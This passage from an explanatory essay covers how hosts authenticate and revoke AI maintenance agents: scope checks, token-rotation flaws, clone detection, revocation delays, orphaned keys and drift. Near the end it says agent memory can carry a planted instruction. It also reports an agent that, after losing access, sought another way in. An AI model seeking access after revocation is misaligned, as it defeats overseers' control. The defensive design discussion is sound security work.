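An empty set is a subset of every set, so a request with no scopes passes the check whoever sends it. This is harmless if the host then grants nothing. But if later code receives the empty list and fills in the scopes from the old record, the host grants scopes it did not check. A host can prevent this by running the check on the set it is about to grant, or by refusing to fill in missing scopes. In either case, it must never treat a missing value as a request for the old scopes.

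The rule puts very little burden on legitimate agents. To keep read access, an agent can request it by name. OpenClaw's documentation already tells clients to store the approved scopes with the device token and reuse them when they reconnect.

The flaw resembles the one in which `/pair approve` left out the approver's scopes and the gateway skipped the comparison, except that the missing value was S instead of H. NVD classifies CVE-2026-53852 as "failing open", the general term for a check that lets a request through when it can't be completed.

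NVD's record lists a severity score of only 2.3 out of 10, while Corgea lists 5.4. As with the `/pair approve` flaw, a low rating suits a single-user gateway better than Halden's, where the flaw could have undone a limit that Amsel set on purpose. The advisory recommends updating, revoking unexpected device sessions, and making suspicious devices pair from scratch.

Token rotation should only replace a credential, but it has also given out extra access. GitLab's *GHSA-4jpw-hj22-2xmc* (2026) describes a March flaw that let a caller with only `operator.pairing` rotate another device's token into one with broader scopes. If an approver had once cleared that device for `operator.admin`, the caller got an administrator's token and could then run code on connected machines. In April, GitLab's *CVE-2026-42422* (2026) reported that rotation could also produce tokens for roles nobody had approved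 at pairing.

OpenClaw now limits token rotation to the roles in the device's pairing record. A caller without `operator.admin` can rotate only its own device's operator token, and only if that token is no broader than the caller's current session. The gateway returns the new token only to the device that owns it. Approvals have the same limits, which makes sense because a rotation also gives someone a working credential.

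### Detecting a copied key

Signatures from a copied key are as valid as those from the original, so a host needs another way to detect that a copy exists. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard behind passkeys, provides a signature counter for this. The device that holds the key adds one to the counter at each login and includes the number in what it signs. The host stores the last number and checks that the next one is higher.

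Suppose a thief copies the key of Calder's agent just after its 41st login at Halden:

| Who logs in | Number sent | Number the host has stored | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calder's agent | 41 | 40 | Accepted |
| The thief | 42 | 41 | Accepted |
| Calder's agent | 42 | 42 | Alarm |

The thief can't avoid the alarm by guessing a different number, because they must send at least 42 to get in, and the real agent's next number, 42, will then be too low. This assumes that the counter advances only at Halden. ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023), a blog post on passkeys, notes that many security keys use one counter for all websites. If the real key has been used elsewhere, it may return to Halden with 60, and the thief's 42 will go unnoticed.

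The alarm shows Halden that two copies exist but not which one is the thief's. In the example, it goes off when the real agent logs in. The standard, in a passage quoted by the login-software project Shibboleth, says a host should include the alarm in its risk assessment but doesn't prescribe a response. ImperialViolet argues that just rejecting the login is pointless, because the thief will add one to the counter and try again, while a legitimate user will assume the failure is a glitch and also try again. The post's author had seen websites respond this way and had never heard of a counter catching an attack. Ganesan's design revokes the credential instead, which is the better choice for an agent that can change a server.

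Teleport, an access-management product, uses the idea for automated programs, which it calls bots. Teleport's *Bound Keypair Joining Concepts* explains that each time a bot joins, the server gives it a signed document with a sequence number, which the bot must present the next time. A thief who copies the bot's credentials gets in at first, but when the original returns with its outdated document, Teleport locks out both. Bots reauthenticate every 20 minutes by default, so if the original is running, the thief has ten minutes on average before the lock. That is enough for 6,000 requests at ten a second, so the lock only limits the damage.

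Clone detection fails if only one copy ever connects, so a thief who takes the key of an agent that Calder has switched off can continue the count undetected. It also fails when legitimate instances share a key. If Calder runs fifty copies, each with its own counter, they will set off alarms all day, and somebody will turn the check off. Teleport requires a mode named `insecure` for keys that many short-lived programs share, and anyone who has such a key can join without restriction. According to ImperialViolet, passkeys synced between devices never have counters, because the devices would have to agree on a number.

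The check is hardest to use when a system has many copies, and AI agents often run as many short-lived instances. Calder can avoid the conflict by giving every instance its own key and credential. Halden would then know that any key in use in two places is stolen.

### Withdrawing access

After an alarm, Halden has to make sure that every system that accepted the old credential stops accepting it. In the earlier case, Amsel withdraws the agent's access at 20:15 and its token expires at 21:00.

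| Method | How the tool server finds out | When the token stops working | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry | It reads the date in the token | 21:00 | A refresh token gets the agent another one |
| Revocation list, downloaded every 15 minutes | It finds the token on the next list | By 20:30 | It can't reach the list and accepts the token anyway |
| Shared signals | The login service sends it a message | Soon after 20:15 | The message gets lost, or the server never subscribed |

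OpenID's Shared Signals specifications, final since 2025, define these messages. In Ganesan's design, the authenticator subscribes to them and destroys an agent's keys when a company's login service revokes the agent. It also sends its own signal if the machine fails a later attestation. Messages are the fastest method, but their failures are the easiest to miss, so Halden should combine them with a short expiry, which works even if every message fails.

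None of these methods ends a connection that is already open. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41356* (2026), rotating a device token in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.31 left existing connections open, so an intruder who had connected with the old token kept access until the connection ended. The host therefore has to close live sessions as well as refuse new ones.

A backup can also bring back access that somebody withdrew. OpenClaw's migration guide warns that restoring older state rolls back approvals. If Amsel removes a stolen laptop from the device list on Tuesday and restores Monday's backup on Friday, the laptop may be an approved device again. She needs to keep a list of withdrawn keys outside the backup and apply it after every restore.

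There is always some delay before a revocation takes effect, and a host can plan around it. Ramil and colleagues record revocations on a blockchain, where each one counts only after the network has settled it. For large actions, they require a wait between the request and its execution that is longer than settlement takes. Halden could do the same without a blockchain. If a revocation takes up to 15 minutes to reach every server, Halden can wait 20 minutes before removing an account, so that a stolen credential Amsel has already revoked can't complete the removal.

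The longest delay usually comes before all this, between the leak and anyone acting on it. GitGuardian, for example, found leaked credentials that still worked after four years.

### Orphans and drift

An orphaned identity is one that remains on the host after the agent has gone. If Halden ends its contract with Calder and everybody forgets the key in the gateway's device list, the key's scopes still apply, nobody at Calder looks after it, and anyone who finds it on a discarded disk can log in. Clone detection can't help, because the original no longer logs in and so never produces a count that conflicts with the thief's.

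The Kantara Initiative's list of risks, as Biometric Update reported it in November 2026, also includes dormant credentials that an attacker could exploit. Kantara's *The Digital Identity Risk Universe* (2026) says companies must create and revoke permissions for short-lived agents faster than their systems may be able to manage, which is a reason to expect more orphaned accounts. Measurements are scarce. Security Boulevard's *When AI Agents Inherit Your Identity Dark Matter* (2026), an interview about a report by the identity-security vendor Orchid Security, gives a figure of 40 percent orphaned accounts. That figure covers company accounts in general and comes from a vendor, so at best it suggests that companies were already forgetting accounts before they used AI agents.

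Halden can limit orphans by recording an owner and an end date for every key, and by suspending keys that go unused for a while. Calder's agent connects weekly, so a month without use would be a sensible limit. Teleport similarly restricts a bot that goes offline. The bot's certificates expire after an hour, and in the standard mode it can then rejoin only as many times as an administrator has allowed.

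Identity drift is the opposite problem, in which the agent is still there but can do more than it could when it was approved. Kantara's report lists changes to models, memory, tools and access rights as possible causes. Suppose Amsel gave Calder's agent write access when it could only replace settings files from a fixed list. A year later, Calder has given it a stronger model and a command line. Halden's records still list its scope as "write", and no one there has approved anything new, but an agent that can write its own scripts may find files that an administrator's account runs at night.

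*Governable Individuals* (2026), a paper on robots and other agents that keep learning after deployment, describes a gap in ordinary delegation, where a person sets the scope of an agent's authority when granting it and does not decide again when the agent gains new abilities. Attesting the agent again after every change keeps the evidence current, but the paper argues that this leaves the host with a series of snapshots and no lasting party to hold responsible. It proposes giving each agent a fixed boundary. The agent may learn anything within that boundary, with its changes logged, and widening the boundary requires a signature. The paper acknowledges that this depends on a sound way to check what an action will do.

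A workable compromise is for Halden to decide in advance that a new model, tool, set of standing instructions or operator calls for a review. New memories shouldn't require one, because the agent may form some on every visit and Amsel would soon approve them out of habit. Memory can still carry a planted instruction from one visit to the next, so administrative work should take place in a fresh session that doesn't load it.

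### What strict re-enrolment costs

Suppose Calder has 200 customers, replaces its servers once a year, and needs a ten-minute telephone call for each re-enrolment. Calder would spend 33 hours a year on these calls, while a single customer such as Halden would spend ten minutes. Calder would be tempted to copy one key from server to server, which would leave its customers less secure than if they had required less verification. Letting a signed link carry over read and write access removes most of these calls. Lost keys would still require a call, and Amsel would still sign a mandate for each administrative task.

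Strict rules also lock out legitimate agents, as Teleport's *Bound Keypair Joining Admin Guide* describes. A bot that has used all its permitted recoveries stays out until an administrator raises the limit. Raising it by one each time means a person checks the machine at every recovery, but downtime is likely. Raising it by two leaves one recovery in reserve, so the bot can return by itself while the person checks later. That suits a maintenance agent better, provided someone does check. Restoring the Teleport server from a backup can also lock out legitimate bots, because their sequence numbers no longer match the server's.

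Recovering a locked bot can give an attacker a way in. Teleport's guide has the administrator switch the bot's token to `insecure` mode, wait for the bot to rejoin, and switch back. While the check is off, a thief who holds a copy of the key can join too. The thief could even cause the lock by logging in once with the copy, then wait for a tired administrator to mistake it for a fault. Teleport advises ruling out theft before removing the lock, and rotating the key if there is any suspicion of it. Halden would do better to replace the key after every unexplained lock, since an administrator at night can rarely rule out theft.

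A thief who only wants to stop Halden's maintenance can also do so by logging in once with a copied key, because the lock then shuts out the real agent. Amsel therefore needs a way to install an urgent update herself.

If the lock-out affects Amsel's own access, Halden needs an emergency administrator's account that doesn't depend on the gateway, the chat service or the company's login service. This account has to skip the usual checks so that it works when they fail, which makes it the credential a thief would most want. An impostor can also try to get someone to use it by reporting a crisis, such as a lost key an hour before a backup.

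Halden could keep the account's hardware key in a safe and have the server alert every administrator when somebody uses the account. After a lock-out, Amsel should use the account to enrol a new key for herself or for Calder, then return the hardware key to the safe. She shouldn't use the account to restore a device's old scopes in bulk, because that would repeat the mistake in CVE-2026-53852 by hand. No AI agent should be able to reach the account. An agent that has just lost its access may look for another way in, as one in Anthropic's incident log did after a login error, and a recovery password in a configuration file would give it administrative access that nobody had approved.
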